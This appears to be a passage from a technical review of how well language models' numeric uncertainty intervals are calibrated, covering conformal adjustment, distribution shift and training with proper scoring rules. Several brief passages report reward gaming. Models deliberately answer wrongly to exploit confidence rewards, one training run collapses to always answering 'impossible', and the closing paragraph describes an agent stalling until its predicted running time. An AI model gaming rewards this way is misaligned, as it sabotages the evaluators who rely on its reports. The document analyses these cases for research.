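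A fair comparison would allow the same reasoning in all three conditions, which FermiEval did not do. It would also account for cost, since the money spent on 200 samples might buy one stated interval from a much better model.

| | Stated | Sampled | Token-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Ask for two bounds | Ask for one number many times and take quantiles | Ask for one number and add up the probabilities of possible answers |
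| Answers needed per question | 1 | At least 19 for a 90% interval, 199 for 99% | 1 if the answer is a single token, often more otherwise |
| Access needed | Any model | Any model, preferably with a temperature setting | Token probabilities, which many companies limit or withhold |
| Wider at higher levels | Barely in some small models, too little in newer ones | Yes, given enough samples | Yes, up to the limit of the visible tokens |
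| Main weakness | The model may understate its uncertainty | All samples can share the same mistake | Same shared mistakes, and only one line of reasoning |
| GPT-4o-mini's coverage at 90%, 95% and 99% | 63%, 59%, 64% | Described by Epstein and colleagues but not tested | 85%, 89%, 90% |

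## Widening intervals with a record of past errors

A user who has a model's intervals for past questions, along with the true answers, can measure how far the truths fell outside and widen new intervals to match. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. Its most common form, split conformal adjustment, needs only the bounds and the answers, so it works with any model. Epstein and colleagues applied it to FermiEval, following a method from *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019):

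1. Collect n questions with known answers, and have the model give an interval [L, U] for each.
2. Score each question by how far the truth y lies outside its interval, using s = max(L − y, y − U). The score is negative if the truth is well inside.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For each new question, move both bounds out by q, to [L − q, U + q].

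Suppose a user wants 90% intervals on a power-of-ten scale and has 19 past questions with these scores:

−3, −2, −2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 6

Twelve of the 19 intervals (63%) contained the truth. The rank is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest score, q, is 2, so a new interval of 10⁵ to 10⁷ widens to 10³ to 10⁹. If the model's intervals had been too wide, q would have been negative and the bounds would have moved inwards.

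### Why it works, and how many questions it takes

The rank comes from a counting argument, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) set out in general form in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. If the new question is of the same kind as the 19 past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The adjusted interval misses only if the new score is one of the two highest, so it contains the truth at least 90% of the time.

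This argument holds regardless of the shape of the errors or the quality of the model, but the past and new questions must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Drawing all the questions at random from one pool ensures this. A language model can break the condition if it saw the answers to the past questions in training. The shift would then be too small for questions about the future.

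A 99% interval needs at least 99 past questions. With 99 questions, the rank is 0.99 × 100 = 99, which corresponds to the largest score. With 98, the rank is 0.99 × 99 = 98.01, which rounds up to 99, but there is no 99th score. Only an infinitely wide interval would then have the guarantee.

| Nominal level | Fewest past questions | Rank used with 500 past questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 451st |
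| 95% | 19 | 476th |
| 99% | 99 | 496th |
| 99.8% | 499 | 500th |

These minimums give the right coverage only on average over many possible records. A user has only one record, which may contain unusually small misses. With 19 past questions, there is about an 8% chance that the adjusted 90% intervals will contain fewer than 80% of future answers. With 99 past questions, there is about a 14% chance that 99% intervals will miss at least twice as often as they should. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest about 1,000 past questions, which typically keeps the coverage of 90% intervals between 88% and 92%. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested intervals around the numeric grades that language models give to texts and found that average coverage rose to 90% and varied less as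 the record grew.

### The results on FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues found that the adjustment brought coverage on the test questions close to the nominal level for all three commercial models. The table shows the average interval score across the three models; lower scores are better.

| Nominal level | Score before | Score after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25.2% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 27.8% |
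| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59.4% |

Widening the intervals therefore reduced the penalties by more than it increased the width. The gain is largest at 99% because the models hardly widened their own intervals at higher confidence levels, while the penalty for each miss grew tenfold between 90% and 99%.

The paper reports no widths, but the scores set a lower limit on the shift. GPT-4o-mini's score at the 90% level fell by 7.1 points. Moving both bounds out by one power of ten would have added 2 points for width and removed 20 points for each miss. With misses on 37% of the questions, the score would have fallen by only 5.4 points. All bounds and answers in FermiEval are whole powers of ten, so the shift must have been at least two powers. The model's 90% interval of 10⁵ to 10⁷ would become at least as wide as 10³ to 10⁹, which better reflects the model's uncertainty but is precise enough for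 few decisions.

Some of this width probably comes from errors in the answer key. The adjustment widens the intervals to contain the key's answers, so wrong answers make the intervals wider than they need to be to contain the true values.

Coverage after the adjustment is also no evidence that a model estimates its own uncertainty well, since the method reaches the target coverage with any model. Qin and Andriushchenko give this as their reason for testing unadjusted intervals. The width of the adjusted intervals is more informative, because a model with poor estimates or poorly chosen widths needs wider intervals to reach the same coverage.

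### Easy and hard questions

The guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each question or each kind of question. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with two groups of people, one making up 90% of the population and the other 10%. Intervals that always contain the truth for the large group and never for the small one have 90% coverage overall. No method can guarantee the right coverage for every case without further assumptions.

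The same thing can happen with subjects. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) set one threshold for multiple-choice questions on marketing and accounting. The threshold gave the right coverage for the two subjects combined but not for each one separately.

Electricity prices provide a numeric example, although the forecasts came from a neural network trained on prices, not a language model. In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026), the adjustment raised the coverage of 90% intervals for British hourly prices from 89.5% to 91.2%, but coverage stayed at 51.2% in the 123 hours when the price exceeded £150 per megawatt-hour. Selecting hours by their actual price exaggerates the problem, as it does with the largest answers in QuantSightBench. However, selection can't explain all of it, because two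 other forecasting methods did much better in the same hours.

A constant shift widens every interval by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, whether the question is easy or hard. If q is 2, an interval of 10⁵ to 10⁶ becomes 10³ to 10⁸, which is five times as wide on that scale. An interval of 10³ to 10⁹ becomes 10¹ to 10¹¹, only 1.7 times as wide. If the model was right to be more confident about the first question, the shift obscures much of that difference in confidence.

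The alternative is to divide each score by the width of the model's interval before sorting, then move each bound out by q times the width. With a q of 0.5, the first interval would run from 10^4.5 to 10^6.5 and the second from 10^0 to 10^12.

Sesia and Candès (2019) compared the two approaches in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, using 12 datasets on subjects such as bike rentals and house prices. Both reached about 90% coverage, but the proportional intervals were wider than the constant-shift ones on every dataset, by 1% to 15% on average. However, the original intervals needed little correction because they came from statistical models trained on the same kind of data and tuned to about 80% coverage. Language models' intervals often need much more correction, so the choice could matter more for them.

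Proportional widening helps only if a model gives wider intervals where its errors are larger. Renda and colleagues found that pattern for health statistics but not consistently for companies or jobs. Proportional widening also cannot widen an interval of zero width, which FermiEval permits by letting a model give the same power of ten for both bounds. Sesia and Candès had a similar problem with a variant that divides by the distance between the median and a bound. When that distance was close to zero for some past cases, the variant produced extremely wide intervals for others.

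Neither method corrects intervals that are consistently too low or too high. Even if nearly all the true values are above the upper bounds, both methods still move the lower bounds down. A user can instead calculate a separate shift for each bound, allowing 5% of true values to fall below a 90% interval and 5% above it. This takes at least 19 past questions instead of 9.

### The results on population statistics

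*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used proportional widening because its questions mixed percentages with quantities such as salaries. A constant shift learned from salaries could add thousands to a percentage. The researchers divided the distance between the truth and the model's best estimate by the width of the stated interval. They then centred the new interval on the best estimate and extended it on each side by q times the stated interval's width.

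The intervals were widened separately for each combination of model, effort level and dataset, using 30% of the answers as the record of past errors and the rest for testing. The original 95% intervals contained 9% to 44% of the true values. After widening, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations.

The value of q was typically between 2 and 5. The researchers describe this as widening the intervals two to five times, but q multiplies the full width on each side, so the new intervals were 4 to 10 times as wide. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of Americans have some condition and gives a range of 15% to 21%. With a q of 2, the range becomes 6% to 30%. With a q of 5, it runs from below zero to 48%. If the true figure is 40%, only the range with a q of 5 contains it, and half of that range lies below the estimate, even though the true figure is above it.

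These widths depend heavily on single questions. Each dataset had 100 questions, so a record contained at most about 30 answers. At the 95% level, the formula uses the largest score when a record has 19 to 38 answers, so one bad miss or one very narrow interval could set the width for a whole group.

The researchers recommend at least 15 past answers for each model and subject, which is fewer than the 19 that a 95% interval requires. Using the largest of 15 scores guarantees 15/16 coverage, or about 94%. DeepSeek-Reasoner at low effort answered only about 45 questions across the four datasets, or about three per record, which is enough to guarantee only 75% coverage. The researchers marked such groups as having too little data.

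Ouyang and colleagues combined the adjustment with a different forecaster, so their results don't isolate the adjustment's effect. At the start of a task, their predictor's token ranges were 2.1 times as wide as the agents' own, and their average interval score was less than half that of the agents' ranges. Once a task was under way, the predictor's ranges for the remaining tokens contained the true amount 91.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the agents' ranges.

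An adjustment can also reach its target coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested eight conformal methods on an AI judge's scores, from 1 to 5, for answers about images. Several methods, including the one used in FermiEval, had nearly 100% coverage because their intervals spanned almost the whole scale. The best-balanced method had 90.0% coverage, but its intervals were still about 3 points wide, out of a possible 4.

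### After a change of subject or model

The record is unreliable when the new questions differ from the old ones. Renda and colleagues found models underconfident about jobs and overconfident about companies, so a shift learned on jobs could further narrow intervals for companies that were already too narrow. No published study appears to have tested this directly by learning a shift from language models' stated intervals on one subject and applying it to another.

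The closest evidence comes from *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026). It uses language models as judges to estimate chatbots' Elo ratings, which measure how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. The researchers learned the width of 90% intervals from one collection of human votes and applied it to two others.

| New collection | Coverage with the old width | Coverage after relearning the width |
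|---|---|---|
| LMArena 140K | 71.2% | 94.0% |
| ComparIA | 82.4% | 94.6% |

The rating estimates themselves transferred well. Their average error on LMArena 140K was 23.9 points with the old settings and 23.0 with settings fitted to the new data. A user who checked only the estimates would not have noticed that the intervals had become too narrow.

A change in difficulty shifts the error rate in a predictable direction. In *SCOPE* (2026), language models judged which of two answers was better, and the method was meant to keep the error rate at or below 10%. The error rate reached as much as 20% when the threshold was learned on easier comparisons and applied to harder ones. In the reverse case it was 3.5% to 6.7%, so the method was more cautious than necessary.

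A model can need a new record even if only its settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature and numerical precision of eight small models on multiple-choice questions. On one benchmark, sets of answers meant to include the correct one 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for the record, but 63.9% on average when they didn't. Temperature directly changes the token probabilities used to build these sets, so the intervals a model states may be less sensitive to it. A new version of the model could still change both the estimates and the widths of the intervals.

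If only the mix of questions changes, the user can weight past questions to match the new mix. Suppose questions about companies make up 20% of the record but 80% of the new questions. Each past question about a company then gets a weight of 4, and every other past question gets a weight of 0.25. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, this restores the guarantee as long as the errors within each subject stay the same and the record includes every subject that comes up.

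*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates such weights from how similar the prompts are in meaning. Its method had better coverage than the standard one when the subject of multiple-choice questions changed. Similarity may be a weaker guide for numeric questions, since a model can answer two questions about the same company with very different accuracy.

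*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on how much coverage can fall if the old and new questions differ. The limit depends on the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of question and answer follow the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. When the questions are independent and equally weighted, coverage can fall by at most about twice this distance. A distance of 0.05 could therefore reduce 90% coverage to about 80%, and at 0.45 or more the guarantee disappears. Users rarely know the distance, but it is probably close to 1 between school science puzzles and a company's sales forecasts.

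The safest remedy is to collect a new record for the new subject. Nine questions are enough for a 90% interval, but the shift then equals the largest of the nine misses, and there is about a 13% chance that coverage will be below 80%.

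## Whether training widens intervals where it should

A record of past errors can bring average coverage to the nominal level, but it doesn't help the model tell easy questions from hard ones. Training might help with this, because it changes the model itself. It has worked on people to some extent, since feedback on ten questions in Alpert and Raiffa's experiment widened participants' ranges, though not by nearly enough.

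According to Xu and colleagues, a probabilistic forecast should be as sharp as possible while agreeing with the observations. For intervals, this means that they should contain the true value as often as their stated confidence level implies, and be wider on questions where the model's errors are larger. These improvements should also carry over to subjects not covered in training.

Intervals can have good overall coverage without adapting to the difficulty of the question. Suppose half the questions are hard, and errors are normally distributed but five times as large on hard questions as on easy ones. Intervals of a single width can achieve 90% coverage overall, but they will contain practically every easy answer and only 80% of the hard ones. Setting the width separately for each kind of question would give 90% coverage on both, with intervals about 23% narrower on average.

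### Why rewarding accuracy removes spread

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. For numeric questions, a common reward is the negative squared error, which is higher the closer an answer is to the truth.

This reward favours giving the same answer every time. Suppose that, given everything in the question, the true value is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the model's answers vary in the same way, their average squared error is 10² + 10² = 200, half from variation in the true value and half from variation in the answers. If the model always answers 100, it removes the second half, and the average falls to 100. A reward for exactly correct answers has a similar effect, because always giving the most likely answer gives the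 highest average reward.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better, doesn't have this fault. In the same example, answers that vary as much as the truth have an expected score of 5.6, and a constant answer of 100 has an expected score of 8.0.

In theory, ordinary supervised training shouldn't remove the spread either. It raises the probability of the digits in the correct answer, which amounts to applying a proper scoring rule to the distribution over written numbers. But it ignores how far a wrong answer is from the truth, so when the truth is 500, it treats 499 and 900 as equally wrong.

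### Rewarding a set of answers

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reward a set of sampled answers for the quality of the distribution they form. They call this Distribution-Aware Reward. For K answers p₁ to p_K and a true value y, the set's score is

R = −(1/K) Σ |pₖ − y| + (1/2K²) Σ Σ |pₖ − pₗ|.

This is the negative of the CRPS, so higher is better. The first part penalises distance from the truth, and the second rewards distance between the answers. Each answer's credit is the set's score minus the score the set would have without that answer.

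Park and colleagues use an example with a true value of 5 and answers of 3, 4 and 8. The average distance from the truth is 2, and the spread term is 20/18, or 1.11, so the set scores −0.89.

| Answer | Score of the set without it | Credit | Squared-error reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −4 |
| 4 | −1.25 | 0.36 | −1 |
| 8 | −1.25 | 0.36 | −9 |

The 8 is the furthest from the truth but gets the same reward as the 4, because it is the only answer above 5. The 3 gets little reward because the 4 is on the same side and closer. Training compares each answer's reward with the average for its set, so the new reward makes 4 and 8 more likely and 3 less likely. A reward based on squared error would make 8 much less likely.

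Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, separately on five prediction tasks: how long a program would run on a graphics chip, how much memory a Python program would use, and three chemical properties of molecules. During training, the model gave 12 answers per question with its reasoning turned off.

Averaged over the five tasks, the coverage of 90% intervals differed from 90% by 15 percentage points after supervised training, 42 after training with squared error, and 3 after training with the new reward. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 points, so most of the 42-point gap must come from intervals that missed the true value too often.

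### How much of the width came from training

Before measuring coverage, Park and colleagues rescaled the spread of every method's answers with the same recalibration procedure. The spread before rescaling shows how much of the intervals' width came from training. The table gives the standard deviation of each method's answers before rescaling, along with the average error of the model trained with the new reward.

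| Task | Average error | Spread, supervised | Spread, squared error | Spread, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (ms) | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Memory use (bytes) | 29,100 | 2,070 | 0.002 | 303 |
| Solubility | 0.871 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.255 |
| Hydration energy | 2.360 | 0.317 | 0.179 | 0.311 |
| Fat solubility | 0.776 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.128 |

The new reward left more spread than squared error did on every task, but less than supervised training did on four of the five. The spread was also much too small for the errors. On the three chemical tasks, the root-mean-square error should roughly equal the spread if a model is well calibrated, but it was 3 to 8 times as large. A few very large errors may account for some of this difference, but the unscaled answers were clearly overprecise.

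The answers to the running-time questions show the same pattern. During training with the new reward, the 12 answers fell on both sides of the truth 53.6% of the time, up from 37.7%. Well-calibrated answers would do so about 85% of the time, according to the (n − 1)/(n + 1) formula.

The new reward therefore seems to help mainly by making the spread follow the errors better, so that rescaling can produce good coverage. Park and colleagues also found that answers with more spread had larger errors, and that this relationship was strongest with the new reward. A user would still need questions with known answers to do the rescaling.

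The spread might stay too narrow for at least two reasons. One is that the formula includes each answer's zero distance from itself, which makes the spread term too small by a factor of (K − 1)/K. Park and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that it disappears as K grows. With 12 answers and a normally distributed truth, the best-scoring spread is about 15% too narrow, and a 90% interval based on it would contain about 84% of true values. Dividing by K(K − 1) instead of K² would remove the bias.

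The other reason is that training repeats the same questions. If a question has one fixed answer, a model gets the best possible CRPS by giving exactly that answer every time. The programming tasks had about 6,000 training questions each, and training ran for up to 300 steps of 256 questions, or almost 13 passes through the set. A model that starts to memorise the answers is rewarded for certainty, and it may carry that certainty over to new questions where it should be unsure.

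On the running-time task, the new reward produced a worse CRPS than supervised training (0.339 against 0.307), although it was meant to improve that score. Park and colleagues trace this to a few difficult cases and report that the order reverses when they leave out the worst 2%. But those cases matter for intervals, because the ends of an interval have to allow for large, rare errors.

### Training a model to state ranges

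Lin and colleagues trained models to write the two bounds themselves. The models had to give a range for the number of tokens an agent still needed or answer "impossible", as in the group's tests of larger models. Here the agent was working on Sokoban puzzles. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B on 794 examples with correct responses, then used reinforcement learning.

For the supervised stage, they built each target range around the true amount, for example from 30% below it to 30% above it. In the reinforcement stage, the reward for a range was 1.8 times the score used in those tests. That score is higher for narrower ranges that contain the true amount and zero for ranges that miss it. Correctly answering "impossible" earned 0.2.

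The table shows selected runs. It gives coverage for puzzles the agent could still finish and the average reward over all test cases, half of which were impossible.

| Training | Coverage | Median error of the midpoint | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 65.5% | 0.021 |
| Reinforcement only | 0% | no ranges | 0.100 |
| Supervised, ±10% | 26.3% | 45.1% | 0.277 |
| Then reinforcement | 27.9% | 38.9% | 0.289 |
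| Supervised, ±30% | 37.4% | 53.9% | 0.210 |
| Then reinforcement | 46.8% | 28.2% | 0.264 |
| Supervised, ±100 tokens | 52.6% | 42.9% | 0.095 |
| Then reinforcement | 13.2% | 177.6% | 0.126 |
| Supervised, ±500 tokens | 90.0% | 65.9% | 0.074 |
| Supervised, ±1,000 tokens | 96.8% | 182.7% | 0.073 |

Without supervised training, reinforcement learning collapsed, and the model answered "impossible" every time. That answer earned a reward of 0.2 on half of the cases, or 0.1 on average, almost five times what the untrained model earned by attempting ranges.

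Lin and colleagues report that coverage reached only 47% after both stages, in the run that started with ±30% targets, and conclude that precise ranges are a problem of reasoning rather than format. Coverage in that run rose by about 9 points during reinforcement learning, apparently because the estimates improved and not because the ranges widened. The midpoint's median error fell by nearly half, while the published rewards imply that the ranges containing the true amount were on average about 63% as wide as that amount before reinforcement learning and 58% afterwards.

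The model couldn't learn to give wider ranges on harder cases from the supervised targets either. Every target range contained the true amount, and its width was either fixed in advance or dependent only on that amount. A model that imitates ±30% targets learns to put 30% on each side of its estimate, whether it has good grounds for the estimate or is guessing. Targets of ±500 or ±1,000 tokens gave high coverage by applying the same width to every case, and the widest of these ranges spanned most of the 2,500-token budget.

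### A reward that discourages wide ranges

Lin and colleagues' reward, like the score it is based on, isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model believes the remaining amount is equally likely to be anywhere within some range centred on 1,000 tokens. The table shows which interval has the highest expected reward.

| The model's belief | Best-paid interval | Chance that it contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
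| 750 to 1,250 tokens | about 800 to 1,250 | 89% |
| 500 to 1,500 tokens | about 960 to 1,500 | 54% |
| 0 to 2,000 tokens | about 1,280 to 2,000 | 36% |

The best interval's coverage falls as the model's uncertainty grows, because a range that is wide relative to the true amount gets little reward even when it contains that amount. The best interval also lies at the top of the model's range, because the reward divides the width by the true amount and so penalises the same width less when that amount is large. If the reward were instead the interval score at the 90% level, the best interval would contain 90% of the model's belief in every row.

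The results fit this analysis. The run with 27.9% coverage earned a higher average reward than the run with 46.8%, so further training on this reward might well have lowered the second run's coverage. In the run that started from ±100 tokens, coverage fell from 52.6% to 13.2% while the reward rose. Before reinforcement learning, that run's successful ranges had earned only about 2% of the maximum reward, because most were about as wide as the true amount or wider. The model therefore lost almost no reward by giving them up.

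But the reward probably doesn't explain all of the low coverage. Coverage was only 37.4% before the model received any reward, and reinforcement learning hardly changed the widths in the ±10% and ±30% runs. The narrow supervised targets and the inaccurate estimates seem to have caused most of the shortfall, and the reward gave the model no incentive to correct it.

Results on other tasks varied widely. After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.7% coverage on search tasks and 78.5% for costs in the warehouse simulation. On bug fixing, its coverage was 0%, and only about half of its answers were in the required format. Two other small models had 0% coverage on Sokoban.

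Lin and colleagues tested transfer in three cases, with coverage of 10.5%, 0% and 0% on the new task. Two of these involved the models that had already failed on Sokoban, so they had little to transfer. In the third, more informative case, Qwen2.5-7B had 56.7% coverage on the search tasks it trained on but 0% on Sokoban, where its midpoints were typically off by almost 100%. It may have learned how many tokens searches usually take rather than how to judge its own uncertainty.

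### Training on quantiles

In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of Mistral-7B that predicts the next token with one that outputs 200 quantiles of a price, so the model doesn't state its intervals in words. They then used a proper scoring rule to train the whole model on product descriptions and actual prices.

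The training used the pinball loss, which penalises errors above and below a quantile differently. For the 95% quantile, each dollar the price is above the prediction adds 0.95 to the loss, and each dollar it is below adds 0.05. The average loss is lowest when 5% of prices are higher than the prediction. Adding the losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles and multiplying by 20 gives the interval score at the 90% level. Quantile training is therefore equivalent to training with the interval score at many levels at once.

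Piskorz and colleagues used the same loss for their probes, but the target was a model's own answers. Vedula and colleagues used actual prices as the target, so a quantile too close to the middle increased the training loss.

The calibration error in the table is the average gap between each quantile's level and the share of prices below it.

| Prices | Training examples | Average error | Width of 95% interval, relative to price | Calibration error |
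|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 500,000 | 16.9% | 92% | 0.042 |
| Used cars | 350,000 | 6.3% | 20% | 0.054 |
| Boats | 8,000 | 21.2% | 128% | 0.076 |

The intervals were narrowest for cars, where the errors were smallest, and widest for boats. Each row comes from a separately trained model, so this encouraging pattern doesn't show that one model gives wider intervals on its harder questions. Vedula and colleagues do show individual examples of narrower distributions for standardised products and wider ones for items whose prices vary more.

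They describe the calibration as strong, but the calibration error averages over all quantiles, and a small average can hide a larger error at the extreme quantiles. If the errors were normal and the whole calibration error for cars came from distributions that were too narrow, the 95% intervals would contain only about 84% of prices. The widths support this reading, since with normal errors a 95% interval should be about 4.9 times as wide as the average error, and for cars it was only 3.2 times as wide. For Amazon products and boats the ratios were 5.5 and 6.0, so the calibration error there may have other causes, such as estimates that tend to be too high or too low.

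The data may also have made the task easier. Vedula and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove listings whose prices looked wrong, including from the test sets. This removed about a sixth of the Amazon listings. They checked a sample against human judgements and found over 94% agreement, but anyone using the model on unfiltered listings should expect more misses.

Learning a distribution didn't reduce accuracy. On all three datasets, the median of the predicted quantiles was closer to the price than the estimate of a Mistral-7B trained on squared error. For cars, the average error was 6.3%, compared with 9.8% for the Mistral-7B. A company with plenty of past prices could therefore use this method to get good estimates and usable intervals from one model. But the model can no longer write text, and Vedula and colleagues tested it only on prices, though they expect the method to work in other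 fields.

### Stated probabilities for ranges of values

The closest work to training stated intervals with a proper score is *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its models predicted how much faster or slower a program for a graphics chip would run than a reference version. They divided 100% probability among eight ranges of relative speed, and a reader can derive an interval from these probabilities.

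Khan and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B with three rewards. One depended only on whether the model gave the highest probability to the correct one of eight ranges. The other two added either the CRPS or the Brier score. The Brier score here is based on the squared gaps between the eight probabilities and the outcome. The calibration error uses the highest of the eight probabilities as the model's confidence.

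| Reward | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.441 |
| Correct range only | 0.410 |
| Correct range and CRPS | 0.416 |
| Correct range and Brier score | 0.335 |

The best version's confidence was still off by about 34 percentage points, even though the test programs came from the same six tasks as the training programs. Adding the Brier score to the reward made confidence a better guide to the size of the errors, which shrank almost steadily as confidence rose. With the reward for correct ranges alone, confidence tracked error size less closely than before training.

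Khan and colleagues were surprised that the CRPS did worse than the Brier score, since the CRPS accounts for distance. Their scaling may be part of the reason. They divided the CRPS by seven, so when a model put all its probability on the range next to the correct one, the CRPS penalty was 1/7 and the Brier penalty was 1. The reward for the correct range was 1 in both versions, so for near misses the CRPS version gave the model much less reason to spread its probability.

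### What training on percentages adds

Training works better for percentage confidence in an answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. On questions like those used in training, its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%.

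On six other sets of questions, including mathematics and general knowledge, the calibration error was 0.21 with this reward, 0.46 with the reward for correctness alone and 0.40 for the untrained model. Training with this reward thus cut the error by about half on new subjects, which is the best evidence that such training transfers. This result may not apply to intervals, because a model can learn to lower its confidence in general without learning how far its numbers tend to be from the truth.

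Such rewards can also backfire. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied when a model can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly. Suppose the only reward is the negative of the squared gap. A model that is 60% sure and says so has an expected reward of −0.24, but it can get nearly 0 by giving an obviously wrong answer with almost no confidence. Damani and colleagues' extra point for a correct answer raises the honest model's expected reward to 0.36, so answering wrongly no longer earns more. But if the penalty for the gap is doubled, a model that is 30% sure again does better by answering wrongly. Tan and colleagues found that models exploit such rewards on real datasets.

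### Training with the interval score

No published study appears to train a language model's stated intervals with the interval score, although Qin and Andriushchenko proposed it. Lin and colleagues' experiment seems to be the only test of whether training on stated ranges transfers to another task.

A proper score might not be enough, because the training method can distort it. Park and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used GRPO, a common method that compares a model's answers to the same question. GRPO subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward, then usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division puts questions with large and small differences in reward on the same scale, but the interval score depends on those differences.

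At the 90% level, the score puts the upper bound in the right place because raising the bound gains 19 times as much when the truth lies above it as it loses when the truth lies below it. Suppose a model gives several intervals for each question, and either all of them contain the truth or all of them are too low. After the division, questions with misses no longer count about 19 times as much as the others. If the sampled bounds vary only slightly and independently, training then balances at about 40% coverage instead of 90%.

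This is a calculation under simple assumptions, and nobody seems to have tested it. Leaving out the division would restore the correct balance. The same division may have narrowed the spread in Park and colleagues' experiment, though probably by less, because the CRPS doesn't multiply the distance of a miss by 20.

The score would also need protection against unit errors. Capping the penalty would provide this, but would narrow the intervals if some of the extreme values are genuine. For example, if 3% of true values lie beyond the cap on each side, the best-scoring 90% interval would contain only 84% of true values.

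Models could also exploit an interval reward when they control the quantity they are predicting. For example, an agent that predicts its own running time can wait until it reaches the lower bound of its interval, much as GPT-6 Astra sometimes slept until its set time was up. Lin and colleagues avoid this by using recorded runs, where the model can no longer change how many tokens it used.
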